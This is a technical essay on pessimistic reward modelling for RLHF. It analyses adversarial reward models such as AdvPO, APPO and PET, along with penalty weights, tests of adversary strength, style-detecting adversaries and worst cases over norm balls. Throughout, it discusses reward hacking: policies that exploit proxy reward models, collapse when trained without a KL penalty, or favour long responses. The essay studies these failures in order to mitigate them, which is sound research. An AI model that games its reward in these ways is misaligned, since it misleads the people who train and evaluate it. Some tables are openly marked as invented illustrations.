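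With a fixed weight on the average loss, the adversary lowers the policy's relative value by as much after a million comparisons as after a thousand, even though the larger dataset gives much stronger evidence against that shift. If the fixed weight is on the summed loss instead, pessimism shrinks faster than uncertainty as the dataset grows. To keep the slack constant as the number of comparisons N increases, the weight on the sum has to fall like 1/√N, and the weight on the average has to rise like √N. A penalty weight tuned on a small pilot dataset therefore has to be rescaled for a larger one.

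### Last-layer features for neural reward models

A neural reward model usually ends in a linear layer that turns a vector of features into a score. If we treat everything below that layer as fixed, the reward is linear and the formulas apply. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, explains that the curvature over all parameters is often intractable to compute, so researchers typically compute it for only part of the model, such as the linear layer or a small trainable adapter.

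*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places a Gaussian prior on the last layer's coefficients and approximates their posterior by a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where H now includes the prior's precision. The standard deviation of a response's advantage (its reward minus an average reward) is then the length of the corresponding feature difference after multiplication by H^(−1/2). Replacing that difference with g gives √q.

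One pass over the preference data collects the feature differences and builds H. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, which fit easily in memory. Samples from the policy and the reference policy give g, and solving one linear system gives q. When the policy changes, only g needs updating.

Sampling noise in g inflates q. With 4,096 features, 50,000 pairs and 500 samples from each policy, the inflation is roughly 0.001 if the new responses vary about as much as the recorded ones. This has little effect when q is 0.04 but a large one when q is 0.001. To remove the bias, one can split the samples in half, estimate g from each half to get g₁ and g₂, and compute g₁'H⁻¹g₂.

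A second way to estimate √q is to refit the proxy on bootstrap samples and take the standard deviation of the refits' relative values for the current policy. This requires no assumption about which layer matters. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the attainable shift at a slack of 20 nats is again 1.26. Five refits determine the standard deviation only to within about a third, and it does not reflect errors that all the refits share. Even so, a large disagreement between the two estimates would be a good reason to distrust the last-layer figure.

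### AdvPO

The closed-form adversary for language models goes back to Zhang and colleagues, whose method is called Adversarial Policy Optimization, or AdvPO. They keep the reward model's features fixed and let the adversary choose any last layer w with

(w − ŵ)'M(w − ŵ) ≤ B.

The worst choice lowers the relative value by √(B·g'M⁻¹g). This is the formula for the attainable shift, with M replacing H and B replacing 2ζ. Because this solution has a closed form, AdvPO needs no adversarial training. At each step it subtracts the corresponding penalty from the proxy reward and updates the policy.

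The matrix M sums the outer product of each response's feature vector with itself, over both preferred and rejected responses, and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix. The loss curvature H uses only the feature differences within pairs. Suppose annotators always compared a list with a list, or prose with prose. The labels then contain no direct information on whether annotators like lists, so H is zero in the direction that separates lists from prose. M is still large in that direction because many recorded responses were lists. If the policy switches from prose to lists, AdvPO treats the change as well covered even though no comparison tested it.

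M also makes the adversary's region smaller than B suggests. The factor p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, and the square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squares, so H is at most half of M in every direction. If the proxy's last layer minimizes the training loss, no adversary in the region can raise the summed loss by more than B/4. Zhang and colleagues chose B from 1, 5, 10 and 15, so the loss can rise by at most 3.75 nats. The likelihood-ratio standard gives about this much for one policy fixed in advance, but roughly 2,100 nats for all 4,096 coefficients together. They picked the value at which the policy's uncertainty stabilized late in training and the validation reward was highest, so B is a tuned setting and not a confidence level.

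Zhang and colleagues found some encouraging evidence for AdvPO in a simulation with a gold reward model. They corrupted 30% of the labels and removed the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. The gold reward eventually fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, and the AdvPO policy stayed closer to the starting model. The uncertainty of its responses also remained stable, but this is weak support because AdvPO penalizes that uncertainty.

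Zhang and colleagues also trained on human preferences and compared the resulting policies' answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
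| PPO with a penalty per response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |

The middle row isolates the adversary best, because both methods subtract the reward of reference responses. On summaries, AdvPO's lead shrinks from 57 points to 16. The tests used 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts, so both leads in that row are a little under two standard errors. Pessimism probably helped, but the reference responses may account for most of the 57-point lead on summaries.

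### Where last-layer estimates break down

The theorem behind AdvPO assumes an infinitely wide network and bounds the proxy's error by the last-layer term plus a constant. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it is the same for every response. This doesn't affect comparisons between responses, but the remaining term alone is not a bound on the error.

An adversary that trains the whole network can also change the features, so it may find a direction that the frozen features lack and shift the relative value by more than √(2ζq). A measured share of 150% therefore usually means that the estimate of the attainable shift was too low. It can also mean that the excess loss was above the slack, and one pass over the training data will show whether it was.

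The opposite problem is harder to notice. If a response that exploits the reward model has nearly the same features in the network as a good answer, g is small and so is the attainable shift. An adversary could then reach 100% of the estimate and still offer little protection. This may happen with standard reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports that outliers in a standard model's feature space did not reliably correspond to responses that exploited the model, unlike in the specially trained model described earlier.

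Directions that no comparison tested are also a problem, because they make H non-invertible. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H. The attainable shift in those directions then depends on the multiple chosen, and dividing the multiple by 100 can make the shift ten times as large. If q changes greatly with the multiple, the data do not determine the attainable shift, and it should be reported as unbounded.

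Other uncertainty estimates also have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that ensembles of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the proxy's error less well than their last-layer estimate, particularly on summaries, and that using five models did not help. A Gaussian process on the same features did about as well on dialogue, but on summaries its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares several other methods, including ensembles and dropout, on three preference datasets and finds that their performance varied with the dataset and the metric. None of these estimates is reliable enough to use without checking it on the reward model at hand.

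### APPO and the penalty on reward differences

Kang and Oh measure the adversary's departure from the proxy differently. Their method, Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), is for control tasks, where annotators compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The adversary minimizes the policy's relative value plus λ times

the average of |[r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)] − [proxy(τ₀) − proxy(τ₁)]|,

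where τ₀ and τ₁ are trajectories from the dataset. The penalty needs no preference labels beyond those that trained the proxy.

The shift formula shows why a likelihood penalty needs a multiplier. The preference loss is an average, so leaving out the multiplier fixes b at 1. The shift then stays the same size no matter how many comparisons annotators provide, and the adversary never converges to the true reward.

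Because the penalty uses an absolute value, a small change in λ can switch the adversary from staying at the proxy to moving as far as its bounds allow. Suppose that 5% of recorded trajectories are of a rare kind and the policy produces only that kind. Lowering the reward of that kind by 1 lowers the policy's relative value by 0.95. It changes the reward difference only in pairs that contain exactly one rare trajectory, which are 9.5% of all pairs, so the average change is 0.095. If λ is above 10, the penalty is larger than the drop in value, and the adversary stays at the proxy. If λ is below 10, the drop in value is larger however far the adversary moves, so it lowers the reward to its bound. A quadratic penalty would instead produce a partial shift at any λ.

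A shift of zero can therefore be the exact solution of this game, and the rule of 2β does not apply. The comparison with leaving the proxy reward unchanged still does. If the adversary has changed the reward, its shift must be at least λ times the average absolute change, because otherwise it would have done better to keep the proxy reward.

Kang and Oh prove their guarantee for λ above the trajectory concentrability, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy and the reference policy produce the same trajectory. Nobody knows this ratio in practice, so λ has to be tuned. In their practical algorithm, λ multiplies the adversarial term instead of the penalty, so a larger λ makes the adversary more pessimistic rather than less. The value of 0.03 in their main experiments corresponds to a weight of about 33 on the penalty.

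On simulated robot tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons per task, APPO's average rank over sixteen datasets was 2.1. The strongest baseline, which used the same kind of reward model without an adversary, averaged 2.3. Results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded in 64% of attempts at pressing a button behind a wall, where the baseline almost always failed, but in only 27% of attempts at a sweeping task, where the baseline reached 87%. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the adversary may not explain these gaps.

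Some offline methods do well even with wrong rewards, because they stay close to the recorded behavior. Kang and Oh used datasets on which policies trained with random or constant rewards fail, so a policy that succeeds there has probably learned from the preferences.

APPO learned successfully over a wide range of λ, though tuning λ improved both performance and stability. Success rates alone don't measure how far the adversary moved at each setting. The practical algorithm trains a value function instead of a reward model, so measuring the shift would first require computing the implied reward of each step, which is the value of the action taken minus the discounted value of the next state.

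## Adversaries that are too weak: causes and tests of strength

An adversary may shift the reward only slightly because the exact solution to its objective lies close to the proxy, or because training stopped before reaching that solution. Lowering the penalty weight helps in the first case but may do nothing in the second. An adversary that was strong against an earlier policy can also be weak against the current one.

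### A penalty weight that is too large

When the penalty weight β is large enough, a toothless adversary is the correct solution to the penalized game. In the example with responses A, B and C, the adversary that lowered C from 1.10 to 1.05 is the exact solution at a β of about 27, so training it longer at that weight would not change it. For the adversary to use the whole slack of 1.92 nats, β would have to be about 0.53.

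An adversary that is too weak leaves most of its slack unused, and its shift per nat of excess training loss is close to 2β. One likely cause is that the code applies a weight meant for the average preference loss to the summed loss.

### Too few or too small reward updates

An adversary that stops early is weak, and it also spreads its penalty badly. Take a policy that answers A and C equally often, and train the adversary by plain gradient descent from the proxy, with β = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.02. Under the quadratic approximation, the scores fall as follows:

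| Steps | Drop in A | Drop in C | Shift per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 0.051 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| Exact solution | 0.051 | 1.33 | 1 |

The proxy minimizes the preference loss, so the loss has zero gradient at the start and the scores of A and C fall at the same speed. The 100 comparisons of A with B soon stop A's score from falling. The four comparisons of C with B let C's score fall much further, but this takes hundreds of steps, so poorly covered responses, where pessimism matters most, are the last to receive their full penalty. C drops below A only at step 17. Before that, the adversary has subtracted similar amounts from the well-tested A and the nearly untested C, and the policy still does best by answering C.

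The last column gives the trace, a shift per nat well above 2β, which is 1 here.

When the policy trains at the same time, the adversary also has to keep up with it. One can check this by recording the policy's relative value under the adversarial reward before and after each block of reward updates. If the policy's updates raise this value by 0.3 and the next reward updates lower it by only 0.05, the adversary is falling behind. Cheng and colleagues guard against this by giving the critic a learning rate of 0.0005, a thousand times the policy's, so that the critic stays close to the worst case for the current policy.

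A fixed ratio isn't always enough. On recordings of a simulated running robot that moved at random, one paper's method scored 3.9, while the best baseline scored 38.8. The paper's explanation is that a fixed learning rate kept the method from converging. That explanation applies to the whole method, so the critic may not have been the part that lagged.

### A linear head on a frozen backbone

The adversaries of Jia and Zhang and colleagues can change only a linear layer on top of frozen features, so they can't lower the score of a summary that exploits the proxy without also lowering the score of a good summary with almost the same features.

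Unfreezing some of the lower layers tests whether frozen features make the adversary too weak. If the shift then grows at the same excess loss, the frozen features were limiting the adversary.

One advantage of a linear head is that its penalized objective is convex, so when a minimum exists, a standard solver can find it, which rules out insufficient training as an explanation for a weak adversary. The solution is also a useful benchmark for an adversary that trains the whole network. The network could reproduce any linear-head solution by leaving its lower layers unchanged, so if its penalized objective is higher than the linear head's on the same preference pairs and sampled responses, the optimizer has failed.

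### An outdated policy

The worst case for one policy may be harmless to the next. For example, the intended adversary for "always A" is harmless to a policy that answers C.

The same thing can happen whenever the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) notes that several methods update the two together for this reason.

Computing the reward shift for several saved versions of the policy can reveal an outdated adversary. A shift of 1.0 for the version the adversary last trained against and 0.2 for the current one suggests that the adversary is outdated. The shift could also be smaller because the data covers the current policy better, so each shift needs to be compared with the attainable shift for the same policy.

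Alternating updates reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the theoretical version of their method, Cheng and colleagues recompute the critic for each new policy and output an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Their practical version has no guarantee for the last policy, so they also report the best of nine saved policies. On one hopping-robot dataset, the last policy scored 85.6 and the best saved policy scored 102.8.

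### Continuing the adversary's training against a frozen policy

The most direct test of strength is to freeze the current policy, keep β the same, and train the adversary further to see whether the shift grows. The test needs several starting points because a network can settle in a poor local solution. Useful starting points are the current adversary, the proxy, a bootstrap refit of the proxy, and an adversary first trained at a much lower β. The low-β adversary approaches the solution from the pessimistic side.

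The continued run needs a fresh learning-rate schedule, because many training schedules shrink the learning rate almost to zero by the end. The shift should be measured on new samples from the frozen policy, because a network can memorize the responses it trains on.

The runs should be compared by their penalized objective as well as their shift, since any adversary can increase its shift by giving up more of the data. Here are invented results for the earlier case with q = 0.04 and β = 0.1, where the exact shift is 0.4:

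| Adversary | Shift | Excess loss (nats) | Objective relative to the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.088 |
| Continued from the original | 0.38 | 1.81 | −0.200 |
| Restarted from the proxy | 0.36 | 1.62 | −0.198 |
| Started from a low-β adversary | 0.41 | 2.10 | −0.200 |

All three new runs end near a shift of 0.4, so the original adversary had covered only a quarter of the distance. The objective is a poor measure of the remaining distance because it is flat near its minimum. An adversary that has gone halfway has achieved 75% of the possible improvement in the objective, and one that has gone 80% of the way has achieved 96%.

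If any run reaches a clearly lower objective, the original adversary had not minimized it. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they found the minimum, because they may all share an optimizer that is too weak or features that are too coarse.

### Lowering the penalty weight

A sweep of β helps with the cases that continued training can't settle. Near the proxy, the exact shift grows like 1/β and the excess loss like 1/β². An undertrained adversary instead has nearly the same shift at every low β after the same number of steps, because its early movement comes almost entirely from the relative value, whose gradient doesn't depend on β. A flat curve therefore means that the learning rate and the number of steps determine the shift.

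| Cause of weakness | More training at the same β, current policy frozen | Lower β, original training otherwise unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight too large | no change | shift grows |
| Too little training | shift grows | little change |
| Linear head on frozen features | no change | shift grows, but at a higher loss than a full network needs |
| Outdated policy | shift grows | shift grows mainly for the old policy |

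The sweep should continue down to a weight at which staying close to the data is clearly wrong. The baseline for judging this is a reward model that scores all responses equally, which gives every policy a relative value of 0 and has a loss of 0.693 nats per pair.

Suppose the proxy gives the policy a relative value of 1.7 and has a loss of 0.600 on each of 50,000 pairs. The constant model's total loss is 4,657 nats higher. When the weight β on the summed loss is below 1.7/4,657, or about 0.00037, the constant model has a lower penalized objective than the proxy. At a tenth of that weight, an adversary with a relative value of 1.6 and the proxy's loss has an objective of 2.7, while the constant model has 1.3. Even a linear head can represent the constant model by setting all its weights to zero. If an adversary still hasn't moved at this β, optimization has failed, whatever the architecture.

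Very low weights can make training unstable because almost nothing limits the rewards. Cheng and colleagues keep the critic's network parameters within a fixed bound after every step, which they found crucial for stable learning across all values of β.

### PET and its reduction to minimization

Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) is a good case for applying these ideas because it simplifies the game and later trains a policy against its reward model without a KL penalty.

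PET plays against policies that apply best-of-n selection to a fixed base model. They all choose from the same kind of sample, so under a given reward r, none can do better than the one that uses r itself to choose. The inner maximum of the min-max game therefore has a known solution, and only a minimization remains:

min over r of V(best-of-n policy for r, r) + β L(r).

Changing r also changes which responses the policy selects. At the policy's optimum, this shift in responses has no first-order effect on the policy's value, so each gradient step can treat the selected responses as fixed.

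In each step, the supervised model writes 64 summaries of a post at temperature 0.7, and the current reward model selects one. The same supervised model writes the reference summary at temperature 0.1. The update lowers the selected summary's reward relative to the reference summary's and also minimizes the preference loss on a batch of recorded pairs, weighted by β = 10. All trained models are versions of Pythia-1B. The reward model starts from the proxy and trains for one epoch with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸.

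This design rules out an outdated policy during PET itself, since the selection always uses the latest reward. The learning rate is a more serious concern because it is a hundredth of the rate that Xu and colleagues use for PPO. With 100,000 pairs and batches of 128, one epoch has about 780 steps. Their optimizer, AdamW, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, and their schedule roughly halves the average rate. Over the epoch, a weight would move by about 0.00001 at most, which is 0.1% of a weight of 0.01.

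Many small coordinated changes can still alter a network's scores if the number format can store them. Xu and colleagues list bfloat16 as their precision. Near a weight of 0.01, neighboring bfloat16 values are 0.00006 apart, so changes this small would be lost to rounding unless the training code kept a more precise copy of the weights, as many setups do. With such settings, we can't assume that the adversary changed during training.

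### What low prediction loss establishes

An exact minimizer of the penalized objective assigns the policy the lowest relative value of any reward model with the same or a lower preference loss. Because the PET reward's preference loss was as low as the proxy's, Xu and colleagues concluded that the PET reward was the most pessimistic among those with low loss.

The argument is valid for an exact minimizer, but the low loss is not evidence that training found one, because an adversary that never moved away from the proxy would also have a low loss.

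Even an exact minimizer can be toothless. The adversary that lowered C by 0.05 is the most pessimistic reward model for "always C" among all those with an excess loss of at most 0.0009 nats. The most pessimistic low-loss model is a strong adversary only if the loss limit allows substantial pessimism.

The penalty weight is another reason for doubt. If the weight of 10 applies to the average loss, as their theorem suggests, then by the rule of 2β the shift at the exact solution is about 20 times the excess loss per pair. A shift of 1 would therefore raise the loss by 0.05 nats, say from 0.60 to 0.65, and few people would call those losses equally low. So either the shift was small, or training stopped early and produced a larger shift with a smaller increase in loss. Early stopping seems more likely, given the tiny learning rate and the results below. In that case, the learning rate and the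 length of training did more than β to determine how pessimistic the PET reward became.

A low loss isn't necessary for protection either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses a different kind of adversarial training to make reward models harder to exploit. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on development data than the ordinary one, but a language-model judge preferred the policies trained on it, and those policies drifted less from their starting model.

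### Policy optimization without a KL penalty

The better evidence for PET comes from the policies trained on its reward. The table lists the four PPO runs of Xu and colleagues. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct judged the summaries.

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |
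| Proxy | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

The first two rows test for a toothless adversary. Such an adversary's scores are almost the same as the proxy's, so a policy trained on it without a KL penalty should collapse in almost the same way. The proxy run is an essential control because it shows that this much optimization is enough to cause a collapse. The PET run did not collapse, so the PET reward can't have been a near copy of the proxy.

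Training without regularization also exposed reward-model errors in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a set of arithmetic puzzles with checkable answers. PPO quickly drove the share of correct answers to zero, while many wrong answers received high rewards. One answer that reached 23 instead of the target 24 had a reward of 4.2.

The test loses its power when training includes a KL penalty, because the penalty itself limits reward hacking, as *GARDO* (2025) notes for image generators. The policy may never reach the responses that the proxy overrates, and in that case even a toothless adversary will look safe. The proxy's 40.2% with the penalty illustrates this.

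Best-of-n selection also puts little pressure on the reward model. Xu and colleagues used the same n for PET training and for the final selection:

| n | Win rate with the PET reward | Win rate with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| 32 | 36.6% | 32.0% |
| 64 | 39.2% | 32.0% |
| 128 | 36.8% | 34.2% |

PET won more often at every n, which is further evidence that its reward had changed for the better. But the proxy's win rate was still rising at 128 samples, so the test never reached the point where that rate collapses. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, adds that the proxy favored long responses and the PET reward showed little of this bias. The PET reward would have kept the bias if the adversary had stayed at the proxy.

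### How far the PET results go

The collapse on the proxy is too large to be sampling error, but the smaller differences are less certain. If the judge compared 500 pairs per policy, a win rate near 40% would have a standard error of about 2 points. PET's 0.6-point lead over PPO with a KL penalty would then be well within sampling error, and its drop from 40.8% to 36.0% under the penalty would be only about one and a half standard errors of the difference.

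A second random seed gave similar results for summaries. Over the two seeds, PPO on the PET reward without a KL penalty averaged 41.4 ± 0.6% (standard error), and PPO on the proxy with the penalty averaged 40.5 ± 0.3%. In direct comparisons, the PET policy beat the KL-penalized policy 57.2% of the time and direct preference optimization 51.2 ± 1.2% of the time. The two-seed results don't include the proxy run without a penalty, so the evidence for its collapse comes from one seed.

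On a second task, models continued IMDB movie reviews in a positive tone. The model that labeled the preferences also scored the results, so this score is the true reward. The PET policy reached 98.3 with the first seed, but its two-seed average was 96.1 ± 2.2, which implies about 93.9 with the second. Direct preference optimization averaged 95.0. All of these results come from small models on two tasks, and a language model, not people, judged the summaries.

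The unregularized test also doesn't show how much of the available pessimism the adversary used. The PET policy only had to avoid the responses that this PPO run would otherwise have found, and a longer run or a better optimizer might find others. PET trained against best-of-64 selection, which can move a policy at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence from its base model, while the PPO policy ended 114 nats from the reference. PET's theorem covers only best-of-n policies, so it doesn't explain why the protection should extend to a policy that far from the reference.

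Part of the protection may have come from slower optimization. If PET shrank the reward differences, PPO might have moved the policy less in the same number of steps, and the PET policy ended closer to the reference, at a KL divergence of 114 against 192.6 for the collapsed policy. Saved policies from the proxy run could settle this. If the proxy policy was already producing poor summaries when its KL divergence was 114, distance alone can't explain PET's advantage. To measure the adversary's remaining weakness, one could freeze the final PPO policy and continue training the PET reward against it. If the reward then shifted much further with little extra preference loss, the adversary had been far from the worst case for that policy.

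## Adversaries that fit the preferences and still say nothing useful

An adversary can change the reward by a large amount, predict the recorded preferences exactly as well as the proxy does, and still give the policy no usable guidance. Held-out preference pairs can't reveal this failure because the adversary changes only the rewards of responses unlike any in the dataset.

### Recognizing the policy by its style

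Suppose that every summary in a preference dataset has fewer than 60 words, and that training has pushed the policy to write about 90. Let s(x, a) be 1 if a summary has more than 75 words and 0 otherwise. The adversary

r(x, a) = proxy(x, a) − K s(x, a)

has the same margin as the proxy on every recorded pair, so its preference loss is identical on training and held-out data. The reference policy writes short summaries too. The policy's relative value therefore falls by K, and the data place no limit on K. Length is only the simplest cue. A stock opening phrase or slight regularities in word choice would work as well, and a large network can combine many such cues.

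A detector that wrongly flags some recorded responses raises the preference loss. If it flags exactly one response in a pair, the proxy scores both equally, and annotators split evenly, the pair adds ln cosh(K/2) nats on average, where K is the penalty for a flagged response. With a slack of 20 nats, 100 such pairs limit K to 1.3, but 10 pairs only limit it to 5.4. The better the network separates the policy's responses from the recorded ones, the larger the penalty it can impose.

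Unlike the vacuous adversary that contradicts the annotators, this one is inside the confidence set, and without a bound on rewards, longer training only increases K. The set is so large that the policy can avoid the penalty only by imitating the reference, whether its own responses are better or worse. A smaller set would help, for example one with bounded rewards or less flexible features. New labels on the policy's responses would also help, because the adversary would then have to fit them too.

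### Fresh labels on the policy's responses

New labels also provide the most direct test. Suppose the proxy scores the policy's responses 1 point higher than the reference policy's, and the adversary subtracts 5 from that difference. The adversary then predicts that the policy's response wins 1.8% of the time. If annotators prefer it in 12 of 20 comparisons, those 20 labels are enough to expose the adversary, because its loss is 48.4 nats, compared with 13.9 for a model that scores all responses equally.

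But if the policy has been exploiting the proxy, and its response wins only one of the 20 comparisons, the adversary passes easily with a loss of 4.4 nats. It correctly scores the policy's responses as bad overall, but its scores may still carry no information about which of them are worse.

Labeled comparisons between two policy responses to the same prompt can settle this. A style detector subtracts K from both rewards, so it predicts the labels exactly as the proxy does. An informative adversary should predict them better. To save labels, annotators can judge only the pairs that the two reward models order differently. If the adversary is right on 60 of 100 such pairs, its lead over chance is two standard errors. If there are no such pairs, the adversary has at most changed the size of the reward differences among the policy's responses.

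Good predictions on recorded pairs are a poor substitute for these labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with five reward models, each trained on a different mixture of recorded pairs and pairs sampled from the starting policy. A stronger reward model labelled all the pairs in place of human annotators. The model trained only on recorded pairs was the most accurate of the five on recorded pairs (76.2%) but the least accurate on the policy's pairs (58.7%), which contain the kind of responses that training would use. The model trained only on the policy's samples scored 63.0% on recorded pairs and 66.0% on the policy's.

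### Good responses that look unlike the data

Another test uses responses of known quality in an unfamiliar style, such as long summaries by experts and equally long ones with the facts changed. For each response, compute the penalty, which is the proxy reward minus the adversarial reward, with both measured relative to reference responses. Here is an invented result:

| Responses | Average penalty |
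|---|---|
| Policy samples | 5.0 |
| Good summaries in an unfamiliar style | 4.9 |
| Bad summaries in an unfamiliar style | 5.1 |
| Reference samples | 0 |

This adversary penalizes unfamiliarity and almost ignores quality. The data cover the good summaries poorly, so penalizing them isn't a fault in itself. The adversary is uninformative because it gives bad summaries nearly the same penalty.

To isolate the cue, a researcher can take a recorded summary that annotators liked and rewrite it in the policy's longer style without changing its content. If the adversarial reward falls by 5, the style caused the fall. Annotators may also dislike the longer version, so they should compare a few dozen originals with their rewrites before anyone calls the penalty unjustified.

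### The spread of rewards for one prompt

A third test needs no labels. It samples 16 responses to one prompt from the policy and compares the standard deviation of the adversary's rewards with that of the proxy's. The rewards must first be on the same scale, for instance by dividing each model's rewards by their standard deviation on reference samples.

A collapse in the spread reveals an adversary that has pushed every reward to the bottom of its range. If rewards can't go below −5 and all 16 responses score −5, the policy has no differences to learn from. A style detector that subtracts the same K from every response leaves the spread unchanged, so this test misses it and detecting it requires one of the other two tests.

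The detector's effect on training can also change abruptly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, samples several responses to a prompt and normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the group has 16 responses. If the detector flags all of them, its penalty cancels and the adversary is toothless, so the policy trains on the proxy reward alone. If one response is in the reference style and escapes detection, and K is large, that response gets a normalized score of about 3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26, almost regardless of quality, so training rewards little except the reference style.

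Razin and colleagues explain why a small spread in rewards slows learning. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over a policy's responses to one prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses. A policy-gradient step makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, so if the rewards are nearly equal, the gradient nearly vanishes. They also prove that the higher derivatives nearly vanish too, so the gradient can't recover quickly. The time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long. The theorem holds for any reward used to judge the result, including the true one.

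The experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. One reward model ranked every pair correctly because it was made by compressing the differences in the simulated true reward without changing the order. Its reward variance was 0.111, while the five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Training on this perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass over the data, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, though over only a handful of reward models.

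High reward variance does not prove that a reward model is good either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. A reward model that separates one policy's responses well may also give another policy's responses nearly equal scores, so the variance has to be measured on samples from the current policy.

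### Worst cases over a plain ball

Some robust methods treat every reward within a fixed distance of the proxy as plausible, without using the preference data again. We can then calculate the worst case exactly, and it depends heavily on how we measure distance.

Take one prompt with n possible responses. Let p be the list of their proxy rewards and π the list of the policy's probabilities. The adversary may use any rewards p + Δ for which the norm of Δ, written ‖Δ‖, is at most δ. The expected reward is then

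π·p + π·Δ.

Only the second term depends on the adversary. The dual norm ‖π‖* is defined as the largest value of π·Δ when ‖Δ‖ is at most 1. Since Δ can be replaced by −Δ, the smallest value of π·Δ in a ball of radius δ is −δ‖π‖*. The worst-case value is therefore

π·p − δ‖π‖*.

When the max-norm bounds the reward error, each reward may be wrong by up to δ, and the adversary lowers every reward by δ. A policy's expected loss is δ times the dual norm of its probabilities, which is their sum and so always 1. This adversary is toothless for any δ, because every policy loses the same amount and the best policy still maximizes the proxy reward.

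In the sum-norm, the absolute errors may add up to at most δ. The dual norm is the largest single probability, so the adversary spends its whole budget on the policy's most likely response. A policy can reduce the penalty by spreading its probability. With proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the candidates are:

| Policy | Worst-case value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 2 − δ | δ is below 1 |
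| First two responses equally | 1.5 − δ/2 | δ is between 1 and 3 |
| All three equally | 1 − δ/3 | δ is above 3 |

Above 3, the proxy's ranking has no influence on the policy. A uniform policy over every string a language model can produce would be useless, because most of those strings are meaningless. This problem is harder to see in an example with only three responses.

Subtracting the reference policy changes the max-norm case completely. If μ is the list of the reference policy's probabilities, the worst-case relative value is

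(π − μ)·p − δ Σ |πᵢ − μᵢ|.

The penalty is now zero for the reference policy and grows with distance from it. Moving probability from one response to another helps only if the second response's reward is higher by more than 2δ, because the adversary can lower that reward by δ and raise the first response's by δ. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and δ = 0.75, the best policy moves the third response's probability to the first and leaves the second's unchanged. When δ exceeds 1, the best policy is the reference policy.

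This ball still ignores how much evidence supports each reward. An adversary's usefulness depends on the shape of the set at least as much as on its size. In the earlier example, A leads B by 0.99 after 100 comparisons, and C leads B by 1.10 after only four. If the reference policy always answers B, the best policy under the ball answers C when δ is below 0.55 and B when it is above, but never A. Under the confidence set built from the preference loss, the best policy answers A over a wide range of slacks, because that set allows C's reward to vary much more than A's.

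Even an ordinary KL penalty corresponds to an adversary of this kind. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) analyzes penalties on a policy's divergence from a reference policy and derives the equivalent set of reward changes. That set depends on the type of penalty, its strength and the reference policy, but not on the preference data.

### Regret in place of value

One response to overly cautious worst cases is to change what the adversary minimizes. Regret is the reward the best possible policy would earn minus the reward the chosen policy earns, under the same reward function. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It starts with distributions over reward functions and proves that, for each prompt, the problem reduces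 to a norm ball around the proxy.

Under the sum-norm, the adversary's best move is to raise the reward of a single rival response i by δ. The best policy then answers i and earns pᵢ + δ, while the chosen policy earns π·p + δπᵢ. The worst-case regret is therefore

δ + max over i of (pᵢ − δπᵢ) − π·p.

The most threatening rival has a high proxy reward and a low probability under the policy. The policy defends itself by giving such responses more probability, starting with the highest-ranked, so the proxy's ranking influences how it hedges. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the two criteria give these probabilities for the three responses:

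| δ | Best worst-case value | Best worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 4 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 58%, 33%, 8% |
| 30 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 37%, 33%, 30% |

Once δ is large enough for every response to have nonzero probability, the regret policy gives response i a probability of 1/n + (pᵢ − average proxy reward)/δ. The second term ranks responses in the same order as the proxy but shrinks to zero as δ grows, so this policy also approaches uniform.

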